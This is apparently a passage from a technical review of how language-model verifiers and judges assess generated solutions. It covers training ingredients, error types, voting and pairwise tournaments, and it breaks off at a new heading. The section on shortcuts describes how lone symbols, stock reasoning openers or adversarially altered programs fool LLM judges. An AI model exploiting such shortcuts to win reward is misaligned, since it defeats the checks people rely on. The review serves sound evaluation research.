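In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) separately tested three resource-intensive parts of verifier training. Their verifiers read two to five programs written by the same generator for the same coding problem, and must pick the only one that passes every test without running any of them. Because the programs all address the same problem, a verifier can't succeed by recognising which problems are hard. Guessing succeeds 32.1% of the time. With all three parts included, average accuracy was 44.4% for a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, 65.1% for one with 7 billion and 80.5% for one with 14 billion. Reading code can therefore reveal a good deal about whether it is correct, although Chi found almost no sign of correctness in easily computed features.

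Long reasoning before the verdict helped the largest verifier most. Verifiers that wrote only a short explanation reached 35.4%, 50.1% and 54.3% at the three sizes, trailing the long-reasoning verifiers by 9 points at the smallest size and 26 at the largest. They also started from a different base model, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Most of the gain at the largest size came from raising the reasoning limit during training from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000.

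The second ingredient, "negatives", refers to a verifier's own mistaken verdicts, not to wrong solutions. All the verifiers saw wrong programs, but some learned only from their correct verdicts. Leaving out the mistaken verdicts lowered scores by about 12.6 points at every size, and the smallest verifier did no better than guessing.

Fresh data, the third ingredient, means the verifier learns from verdicts it has just produced instead of from a fixed collection. Without fresh data, the smallest verifier's accuracy fell by 23.3 points, and it often failed to give a readable verdict. The largest verifier's accuracy fell by only 6.7 points. Training the largest verifier on fixed data also cost less than a fifth as much per step, so a designer with a limited budget could reasonably do without fresh data at that size.

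Sampling more verdicts after training gave modest gains and could not make up for any missing ingredient. Nearly correct programs also remained difficult to judge. The largest verifier was right 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs passed fewer than half of their tests, but 66.8% of the time when they passed 70% to 90%.

### Shortcuts that verifiers learn

A trained verifier can respond to features unrelated to correctness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that generative verifiers sometimes accept responses that contain no solution, such as a lone symbol or a stock phrase that usually opens a chain of reasoning. This probably happens because ordinary training data contain such openings only before full solutions, so the verifier never learns that an opening alone is worthless. The paper also cites a finding that placing a phrase about stopping to think between two candidate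 answers makes reasoning models favour the second.

In that study, adding such empty responses to the training data greatly reduced the problem. Having the verifier reason first or take a majority vote did not eliminate it, and a vote cannot help when the verifier takes the same shortcut on every pass.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested whether the verifiers relied on shortcuts by altering programs in ways known to sway language-model judges, so that wrong programs looked better and correct ones worse. The smallest verifier, trained with the 4,000-token limit, fell to 31.2%, slightly worse than guessing. The largest, trained with the 16,000-token limit, reached 83.7%, about four points lower than on unaltered programs. Larger size and longer reasoning therefore gave some protection, even though the training data contained no altered programs.

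A verifier's shortcuts can lower accuracy even when nobody tries to exploit them. When Cobbe and colleagues chose the highest-scoring solution from a growing number of candidates, accuracy improved up to 400 candidates and then declined. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly scores highest, which is then chosen. Letting several of the highest-scoring solutions vote on the answer reduced this problem. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 candidates and about 30 with 3,200.

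## Which errors reading verifiers miss

When recent models verify solutions by reading them, they accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones. The task affects which mistake is more common.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had language models judge code patches by reading them. The patches came from 35 versions of one coding agent attempting the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and a patch counted as failed if it did not pass the tests for its issue. Among failed patches for the same issue, the judges accepted more of those written by more capable versions. In a follow-up with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, false acceptance was strongly correlated with capability (average rank correlation of 0.94).

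Li showed or hid the agent's closing message at random, and this made no detectable difference, so persuasive writing doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Faulty tests could explain part of it. If the tests reject some valid patches, capable agents probably write more of those, and a judge that correctly accepts them is scored as wrong. Human review of the patches is still pending.

In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), a mechanical checker caught false claims that the models had accepted. The checker rejected 436 of 1,000 first attempts. In 159 of those, the proof was readable and ended with the required conclusion, but at least one step was invalid.

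Models that write a checking program instead of reading each solution tend to make the opposite error, rejecting good work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs to judge the work of AI agents, and GPT-6 Astra ranked first. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of bad work (TNR) but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of good work (TPR). On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs rejected every attempt to fool them but accepted only 23% of the valid solutions.

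### When a verifier solves the problem itself

Zhou and colleagues looked for the causes of both mistakes by testing GPT-4o and 14 open models, each as both generator and verifier, on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Newer models have superseded all 15, so the exact rates are out of date, but later studies have tested some of the same patterns.

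Every model wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The verifiers read eight from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible, checked each one in writing and gave a verdict. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average pass rate of all 15 models.

Verifiers accepted more right solutions as problems became easier, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong solutions they rejected. In their written checks, verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This may be why they accepted fewer right solutions to harder problems, since a verifier that got the problem wrong would reject a right solution.

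A simplified model shows why this affects TPR much more than TNR. Let r be the chance that the verifier solves the problem correctly. Let m be the chance that, when it fails, it reaches the same wrong answer as the solution it is checking. If it accepts only answers that match its own, then

TPR = r and TNR = 1 − (1 − r)m.

Suppose m is 0.1. On an easy problem with r = 0.9, the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.99. On a hard problem with r = 0.4, its TPR falls to 0.4, but its TNR falls only to 0.94 because two wrong answers rarely agree. The pen problem could be an exception if most verifiers that fail it also subtract broken pens from boxes. Then m might be 0.8, and with r = 0.4 the TNR would be only 0.52.

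To test the explanation, Zhou and colleagues had another model look for problem-solving mistakes in the written checks. It found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. Some of the other rejections may have been reasonable objections to faulty steps, since the labels depended only on final answers. Right answers from faulty reasoning are probably more common on hard problems, especially multiple-choice ones.

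The effect of difficulty may also vary by task. Li tested a prediction based on how solvable each task was, and the results were opposite in different domains.

### Why errors by strong generators get through

Generator strength had the opposite effect in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, changing TNR much more than TPR. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so the stronger generator's errors did not simply come from harder problems.

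Weak generators contradict themselves or make visible slips, while strong ones may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, as the $144 trace does after its first step. A separate model that checked for surface-level errors found fewer as generators improved.

A better generator can therefore make the same verifier much less useful as a gate. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95% of right solutions from both generators, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution was right by 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B but only by 1.1 for Qwen3-32B. Verification can thus bring a weaker generator close to a stronger one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering solutions through GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

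Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, found a similar pattern in three stronger models. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent olympiad problems, then checked their own and each other's. All three were best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching its own errors, but GPT-5 was also worst at catching Gemini's, so a model's difficulty in checking its own work cannot be the whole explanation.

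### Whether better solvers make better verifiers

A verifier that solves more problems generally verifies better, but Zhou and colleagues found that how much better depends on the difficulty of the problems. On problems of medium difficulty, with average pass rates of 0.4 to 0.5, the average of the true positive and true negative rates rose almost linearly with the verifier's solving ability. On hard problems, this average improved little with solving ability, levelling off at about 0.65 in mathematics and staying flat in the other two subjects. On easy problems, it improved most among verifiers that already solved about 90% of them.

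The trade-off is different for proofs. Kong and colleagues compared proving and verifying in 11 newer models, using 31 doctoral-level problems and 91 proofs. They counted a rejection as correct only if its stated reason was also correct. Models that wrote better proofs tended to catch more errors (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer valid proofs (−0.49). Proving ability correlated only weakly with overall verification performance (0.21).

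This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that poor solvers wrongly reject right answers, but the kind of problem may explain the difference. When a problem has a short answer, a better solver is more likely to have the right answer to compare with the solution. Checking a proof also requires judging how much justification is enough, and a strong mathematician can set that standard too high.

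Checking a solution still seems easier than solving the problem. Pandit and colleagues had the three generators check their own solutions. On most problems, the generators judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly.

### Proofs judged by experts

The main verification test by Kong and colleagues uses 888 proofs that models wrote for university-level problems. They call it VerifierBench, the same name as the unrelated test of checking programs. Experts with doctoral-level training judged every proof and marked its errors. The last column below gives the odds factor, TPR/(1 − TNR).

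| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 1.6 |

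Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly every valid proof, but it also accepted 62% of the invalid ones, so its approval is weak evidence that a proof is valid. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected about twice as many invalid proofs, but it also rejected about one in five valid ones. It was even stricter on the 94 proofs held out to test the trained AdvancedMathBench verifier, where it accepted 63.2% of valid proofs and rejected 80.0% of invalid ones.

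#### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

GPT-5.5-xhigh's true negative rate, the share of flawed proofs it rejects, falls by 18 points when a rejection counts only if the stated reason matches the experts' analysis. A strict verifier rejects some flawed proofs because it flags something harmless while missing the real error.

The rate at which GPT-5.5-xhigh rejects valid proofs gives a rough idea of how often it rejects invalid ones without finding the real flaw. It found the real flaw in 55.1% of invalid proofs and rejected 21.1% of valid ones. If it also rejected 21.1% of the invalid proofs whose flaw it missed, that would add 9.5 points to its rejection rate on invalid proofs, about half of the drop. The rest may come from objections that were partly right, or from flawed proofs containing more to object to. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.8, which rarely rejects valid proofs, gives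 2.3 points, most of its 2.9-point drop.

If a verifier is used only to filter out wrong solutions, rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason still helps. But verifiers that do this also reject some valid proofs, and their mistaken objections mislead anyone who tries to repair the flawed proof.

#### The errors that slip through

Kong and colleagues classified the invalid proofs that two verifiers had accepted.

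| Type of error | Missed by GPT-5.5-xhigh | Missed by Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims, miscalculations | 74 | 152 |
| Structure: incomplete arguments, wrong references to earlier steps | 25 | 59 |
| Strategy: proving the wrong thing or misreading the problem | 11 | 34 |
| Assumptions: unsupported premises, misapplied theorems | 1 | 5 |
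| Other | 1 | 1 |

Reasoning and structural errors make up 88% of GPT-5.5-xhigh's misses and 84% of Intern-S2-Preview-35B's. These shares don't show which type is hardest to detect, because they also depend on how many errors of each type the proofs contained. For example, verifiers may have missed few faulty assumptions because such assumptions are easy to spot or because they were rare. GPT-5.5-xhigh seems to miss errors it seldom makes. Structural errors account for 22% of its misses but only 2% of the failures in its own proofs.

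Two steps from the study by Pandit and colleagues show what such errors look like. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted both.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point, then treated it as true everywhere and matched the coefficients on both sides. This is invalid because different expressions can be equal at one point, as x² and 2x are when x is 2. Seed-OSS-36B never mentioned the unsupported generalisation.

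In one proof, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number α as m + β and split the argument into cases, but it considered only odd m with β between 2/3 and 1. Human annotators pointed out that it had ignored even m with β between 0 and 1/3, which includes α = 2.1. They also found that it had not properly justified its use of a theorem.

Even if Claude Sonnet 4's argument in the second step is correct for the case it considered, the proof is still incomplete. A verifier has to notice what is missing, but it may fill the gap itself instead. Naik and colleagues found that small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than frontier models, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

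Weak verifiers can accept almost everything. Pandit and colleagues had experts label 1,860 steps, and Llama-3.3-70B's reported averages imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones. Under their strict labels, any step that builds on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. In the $144 trace, 9 × 8 = 72 would count as wrong even though the multiplication is correct, so a verifier that checked each step in isolation would miss it.

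Longer reasoning improved verification. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its balanced F1 score (the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates) rose from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by gpt-oss-20B was barely better than a single judgment.

### How the choice of wrong solutions changes the score

A result from economics looks far better than any of these. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models find errors planted in policy evaluation papers, which estimate the effects of measures such as taxes and laws. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. The best models found five in six in February 2026, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to find 99%.

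That figure applies to papers with a single error, and detection got worse when a paper contained several. It also doesn't account for false alarms, since a verifier that flagged every passage would find every error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high. They also found that the verifiers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to use for deciding which papers didn't need human review.

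GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently a close relative of Codex 5.6 Sol, had more trouble with errors that nobody had planted. *SnapJudge* (2026) gave it 17 proofs from withdrawn conference submissions in which reviewers had identified a flaw, and 13 that reviewers had described as correct. When each flawed proof was paired with each correct one, the model gave the flawed proof a higher severity score in 81% of pairs. With so few proofs, the true figure could plausibly be from about 65% to 97%. The 81% also reflects false alarms, while the 99% for planted errors does not, so the difference between the two figures isn't due only to whether the errors were planted.

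Many planted errors are probably easier to find than errors the generator makes itself, because the rest of the text still fits the original solution. For example, if someone edits the correct pen solution to say 8 − 3 = 6 but leaves the next line as 5 × 12 = 60, the two lines are inconsistent. The $144 trace has no such inconsistency because the generator carried its mistake through to the end.

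A careful person can avoid leaving such clues. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had people plant subtle errors in solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and two experts graded the 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements most. The experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.53 without a reference solution, or reached 0.70 with one and a marking scheme. Assigning partial credit is harder than deciding whether a proof is valid, so these scores don't show that the models missed the errors.

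Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions to the same problems. Other models agreed with the intended grades slightly more on these solutions than on those with errors planted by people, by 0.07 on average. A designer who uses a model to create wrong examples may therefore get an easier test.

Other tests use wrong answers that are even easier to reject. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested a language-model judge that decides whether science answers meet specific criteria. The judge credited none of 100 vague answers and rejected 92% of fluent answers taken from a different question in the same subject. These results show that the judge checks whether an answer is relevant, but a relevant answer with one bad step would be a much harder test. Some models fail even easy tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier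 errors, cites a study in which Llama-3-70B accepted lone symbols and stock opening phrases about 81% of the time.

The 888 expert-judged proofs lie near the other extreme. Kong and colleagues selected them, like their training proofs, because repeated judgments of them disagreed. This removed easy errors and probably also valid proofs that every run would have accepted, so both TNR and TPR would likely be higher on an unselected set of proofs.

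A verifier's accuracy also depends on where the wrong solutions come from. The verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had a balanced F1 of 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, which uses solutions by weaker models, mostly to problems with short answers. It scored 37.3 on the olympiad solutions of Pandit and colleagues.

How well a verifier appears to catch errors can depend heavily on which wrong solutions it is tested on. For example, a hypothetical verifier might accept 90% of right solutions and reject 99% of solutions with obvious errors, but only 40% of wrong solutions that closely resemble right ones.

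| Wrong solutions in the test | TNR | Precision at a pass rate of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors only | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| 30% look-alikes | 0.81 | 95% |
| 80% look-alikes | 0.52 | 88% |
| Look-alikes only | 0.40 | 86% |

All four rows describe the same verifier. If 30% of a generator's wrong solutions are look-alikes, only the second row predicts how a gate will perform. If an upgrade then removes most of the obvious errors, the third row might apply instead. The safest test set is therefore an unselected sample of the current generator's own solutions. Planted errors and deliberately confusing ones are still useful for finding what a verifier misses.

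### False alarms

Tests that focus on catching errors can miss how often a verifier rejects correct solutions. In *Checking the Checkers*, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

Verifiers seem to reject valid proofs mostly because they are too strict. In the test by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for this reason. It often treated a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs, but five of those rejections came from misinterpretation.

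The wording of the task can make a verifier less accurate. Xu and Zhang's judge agreed with the reference verdict 92.8% of the time when a criterion described something a good answer should contain. But when a criterion described a mistake to penalise, the judge reported that mistake in 39% of the answers that didn't contain it. It was especially prone to treating omissions as errors. Xu and Zhang took the reference verdicts from other language models, so some of these false alarms could be real mistakes.

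Naik and colleagues saw a similar effect when they told models to grade proofs strictly, step by step. The models rejected many more correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. The researchers suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss the proof's overall structure, which can resolve what looks like a problem in a single step.

A verifier can also penalise something that the designer doesn't care about. In Li's comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge preferred the agent whose success rate was nine points lower, because it penalised the other agent for a procedural habit that the task's own scoring ignored.

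*SnapJudge* tries to prevent such overreactions with a prompt that tells the judge every published proof has some problem, such as a compressed step. The judge rates the worst defect from 0 to 10 and must quote exactly the passage that contains it. Scores of 1 to 4 are normal for a competent proof, while 9 or 10 requires a false claim and at least a sketch of a counterexample. The designer can then decide how serious a defect must be for the gate to reject a proof.

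## Comparing several answers to the same problem

Deciding how serious a defect must be is hard for a verifier that sees only one solution. If the generator attempts a problem several times, the verifier can compare the attempts and choose the best one. This is often easier, because attempts at one problem share its topic, wording and difficulty. In simplified form,

score = effect of the problem + effect of the solution + noise,

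and subtracting one attempt's score from another's removes the first term. The attempts can still differ in length and style, so the remaining difference is not purely a matter of correctness, but it is closer to correctness than the raw score.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to compare answers is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples several attempts and returns the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. It can succeed even when most attempts are wrong, as long as no single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

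Suppose three of eight attempts at the pen problem end in $120, the right answer. If the other five end in $144, $144, $192, $96 and $168, $120 wins by three votes to two. If four of them end in $144 and one in $192, $144 wins by four votes to three. The pass rate is the same in both cases, and only the spread of the wrong answers differs.

With more attempts, the vote settles on whichever answer the generator is most likely to give, right or wrong. Iyengar reports that on 128 competition mathematics problems, voting over attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped improving near 43% accuracy, while the chance that at least one attempt was right reached 98%. Voting also requires final answers that software can match, which rules out most proofs and programs.

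### How often wrong answers coincide

Althoubi measures the spread of wrong answers with the collision index, the chance that two wrong attempts at the same problem, drawn at random, give the same answer. If n attempts are wrong and nₐ of them give the answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In the first pen example, only the two answers of 144 match, so C = (2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.1. In the second, four answers match, so C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

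Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning because the weights stay the same. The table also gives the share of problems on which voting is at risk, meaning that fewer than half of the eight attempts were right. Each cell gives the value with reasoning off, then on.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Problems at risk, 8B | Problems at risk, 32B |
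|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

Reasoning raised the collision index in all ten comparisons. This may be because a model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the index covers fewer and harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where the model produced at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is that they are all in the same direction. They also all come from two closely related models.

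Reasoning also reduced the share of problems at risk in every comparison, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts closed about a quarter of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and 100% for both the four reasoning models and the other four. On problems where only one to three attempts were right, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This is consistent with reasoning models' errors being more concentrated, but Althoubi had too few such problems to confirm it.

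Concentrated errors matter more when a gate uses the size of the majority as its score, because a model that repeats the same mistake can give a wrong answer as large a majority as a right one. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, the pooled AUROC for predicting correctness from agreement among Qwen3-8B's attempts was 0.869 with reasoning off and 0.805 with it on.

### Weighting the votes

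A vote can give more weight to some attempts than to others. *Test-Time Calibration for Parallel Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Tang, Chen and Cavallaro, 2025) describes a version that adds up the verifier's scores for each final answer. Suppose two attempts at the pen problem reach 120, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and three reach 144, with scores of 0.5 each. A plain vote picks 144, but the weighted vote picks 120 because its scores total 1.7, compared with 1.5 for 144.

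Weights taken from the generator's own output seem to add little to plain voting. Althoubi tried seven such methods with eight models on five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. None improved significantly on plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, so weighting could not have raised accuracy by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Where the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

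Taubenfeld and colleagues found that confidence weighting clearly reduced the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy. A weighted vote could do this without being more accurate than a plain vote once both have many samples. The studies also used different models and confidence signals.

### Deciding when to vote

Voting lowers accuracy on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model chooses the right option 30% of the time and one of the wrong options 45% of the time, a vote over many attempts will almost never be right, while a single attempt has a 30% chance.

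Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested voting on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. A vote over 64 attempts was less likely to be right than a single attempt on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions. Both models are small and have no reasoning training, and Llama-3-8B is barely better than random guessing on this test, so voting should hurt on fewer questions with current models.

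Ideally, a gate would recognise the questions on which voting helps. Choosing the best number of votes for each question with the answer key in hand would have raised accuracy to 48.6% and 44.0%, although these figures are somewhat inflated because Bahuguna used the same attempts to choose the number and to score it. Bahuguna tested two gates that work without the key:

- The agreement gate draws eight attempts and returns the most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise it votes over 64.
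- The entropy gate draws four attempts and returns their most common answer if the model's average uncertainty about its next token is low. Otherwise it also votes over 64.

Neither gate changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points compared with always voting over 64 attempts, but the agreement gate reduced the average number of attempts to 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and 46 for Llama-3-8B.

The entropy gate failed at least partly because it averaged over about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. Measuring confidence at the answer token did not solve the problem. Across all questions, a large margin over the next option was 5.9 percentage points more common for right answers than for wrong ones, but Bahuguna detected no difference between right and wrong answers to the same question.

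The agreement gate failed because agreement was weak evidence. When at least 75% of attempts agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna leaves the cause open. Althoubi's suggestion that reasoning concentrates errors on the same wrong options cannot explain these results, because neither model had reasoning training. But errors on this benchmark are concentrated even without reasoning. With reasoning off, Althoubi measured a collision index of 0.61 to 0.65, compared with the roughly 0.33 expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

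Much stronger models show the same weakness. Bahuguna cites a study in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of all errors stayed the same across at least 80% of the versions. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their mistakes were independent, so a vote between them would miss many of these errors.

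### Reading two solutions side by side

A pairwise verifier reads two solutions to the same problem and returns a preference or a pair of scores. The two pen traces already differ in the first line, where one has 8 − 3 and the other has 12 − 3. The verifier can therefore check whether the broken pens should be subtracted from the pens in a box or from the boxes, instead of searching a single fluent solution for a possible flaw.

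Guan and Du (2026) give a similar example in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. The problem is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different. Two solutions find the same eight arrangements with the 7 in a fixed place. One stops at 8, while the other multiplies by the seven possible places for the 7 and gets the correct answer, 56. The shorter solution looks complete when read alone, but comparing the two draws attention to the missing factor of seven.

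Their method runs a knockout tournament of seven matches among eight attempts. In each match, a language model compares two solutions five times, each time on a different aspect, such as logical soundness or correct units. It can also answer "no preference", since both solutions may be right or both wrong. The solution with more votes advances. Guan and Du compared this with two alternatives that used the same language model. In the first, the model judged each solution separately, deciding whether to approve it on each of the same five aspects. The second ran the same tournament with five general judgments of which solution is better. The table gives accuracy with GPT-5.2 as the generator and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge.

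| Method | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
| Separate approvals on five aspects | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% |
| Tournament with general judgments | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% |
| Tournament with five aspects | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% |

The aspect tournament beat separate approvals in all 15 combinations of generator and task tested, although some margins were small. On HMMT, a mathematics contest, the reported gain was three problems out of 93. The tournament with general judgments did worse than separate approvals in nine of the ten combinations tested, so comparison helped only when the judge also had specific aspects to compare.

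The tournament uses more compute than separate approvals. Guan and Du present each pair in both orders, so eight attempts require 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 calls with two solutions in each prompt. Separate approvals require 40 calls with one solution in each prompt.

A knockout can also eliminate the right answer early. Across models and tasks, the five-aspect vote picked the right solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a right and a wrong one. If only one of the eight attempts is right, it has to win three matches in a row. If the matches are independent, its chance of winning all three is between 47% (0.78³) and 78% (0.92³). A random pick would find it 12.5% of the time.

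#### Turning comparisons into a ranking

Other systems let every attempt play several matches and then compute a ranking. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDeepThink*, use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from match results. It gives each solution i a strength sᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)),

and chooses the strengths that best fit the observed results, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. This accounts for the opposition. When each of 20 programs meets only four random opponents, a program that wins three matches against strong ones ranks above a program that wins three against weak ones.

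*Mid-Harness* (2026) applies comparison to agents working in a command-line terminal and chooses more deliberately which candidates to compare. It first compares neighbouring candidates in a ring, then uses the results to select a few reference candidates, called pivots, for further comparisons. The final ranking averages the results of both rounds and accounts for how strongly the judge preferred each winner.

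Comparing two programs directly has a smaller advantage over judging them separately than Zhou and colleagues report. On 500 pairs of a right and a wrong program, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right one 86% of the time when it saw both. It scored 59% when it judged them separately, but a pair counted as a success only if both verdicts were right. If a coin toss settled the pairs where both programs got the same verdict, separate judgment would pick the right program roughly 79% of the time, so the fair difference is closer to 7 points than to 27.

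The same study includes another test, on 64 hard programming problems with 20 attempts each. A random attempt was right 11% of the time. Choosing with 40 comparisons raised this to 23%, and choosing with 280 judgments of individual attempts raised it to 26%. Comparison took much less computation here but was not more accurate. Zhou and colleagues report a final accuracy of 50%, but that also depends on rewriting the programs in response to the judge's criticisms.

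#### Training a pairwise verifier

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen3-8B for the task with reinforcement learning, whereas the systems above use general-purpose models. The model reads a problem and two solutions, reasons about them, and rates each solution from 0 to 10. A rating v becomes a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v that the solution is right. The reward for that rating is log p if the solution is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong, and the total reward is the sum for the two solutions.

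A rating of 10 therefore scores −0.11 if the solution is right and −2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 scores −0.69 either way. The verifier scores highest on average when its rating matches its real confidence. For a solution with an 80% chance of being right, the best rating is 8.75.

In some training pairs, both solutions were wrong. At first the verifier gave nearly everything a high score, but with training it learned to rate both solutions low when neither was right. Garg and colleagues used this to save computation by starting with two attempts and drawing more only if the verifier rejected both. This was more accurate than majority voting when few attempts were allowed. When more were allowed, it was about equally accurate and generally used fewer tokens.

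#### Position bias

Language models often prefer a solution because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose a model judging two solutions picks the right one 95% of the time when it comes first and 65% of the time when it comes second. If the right solution always came second in a test, the judge would score 65%, well below its 80% average across both orders.

Zhou and colleagues randomise the order of the answers, which gives this judge an average accuracy of 80%. Guan and Du ask for a judgment in each order and choose at random if the two disagree. This also gives 80%, because the chance that both judgments are right plus half the chance that only one is always equals the average of the judge's accuracies in the two orders, 95% and 65%. The second judgment helps only if the system treats disagreement as a sign of doubt. If the judge's errors in the two orders are independent, the two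 judgments agree 63.5% of the time, and the shared verdict is then right 97% of the time. Pairs on which they disagree could go to a stronger judge.

#### When every attempt is wrong

A tournament has a winner even if all the attempts are wrong. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, half of the 64 hard problems had no right program among the first 20 attempts. Bradley–Terry strengths can't show whether any attempt is right, because adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged. The "no preference" option can't show this either, since it applies both when two solutions are right and when both are wrong.

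A gate therefore also needs an absolute judgment, such as the ratings that Garg and colleagues trained or a separate check of the winning answer. Adding attempts from another model makes an all-wrong set less likely, but the benefit is smaller when both models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the pass rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on mathematics problems. Mixing the two raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent.

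### Resampling until the verifier accepts

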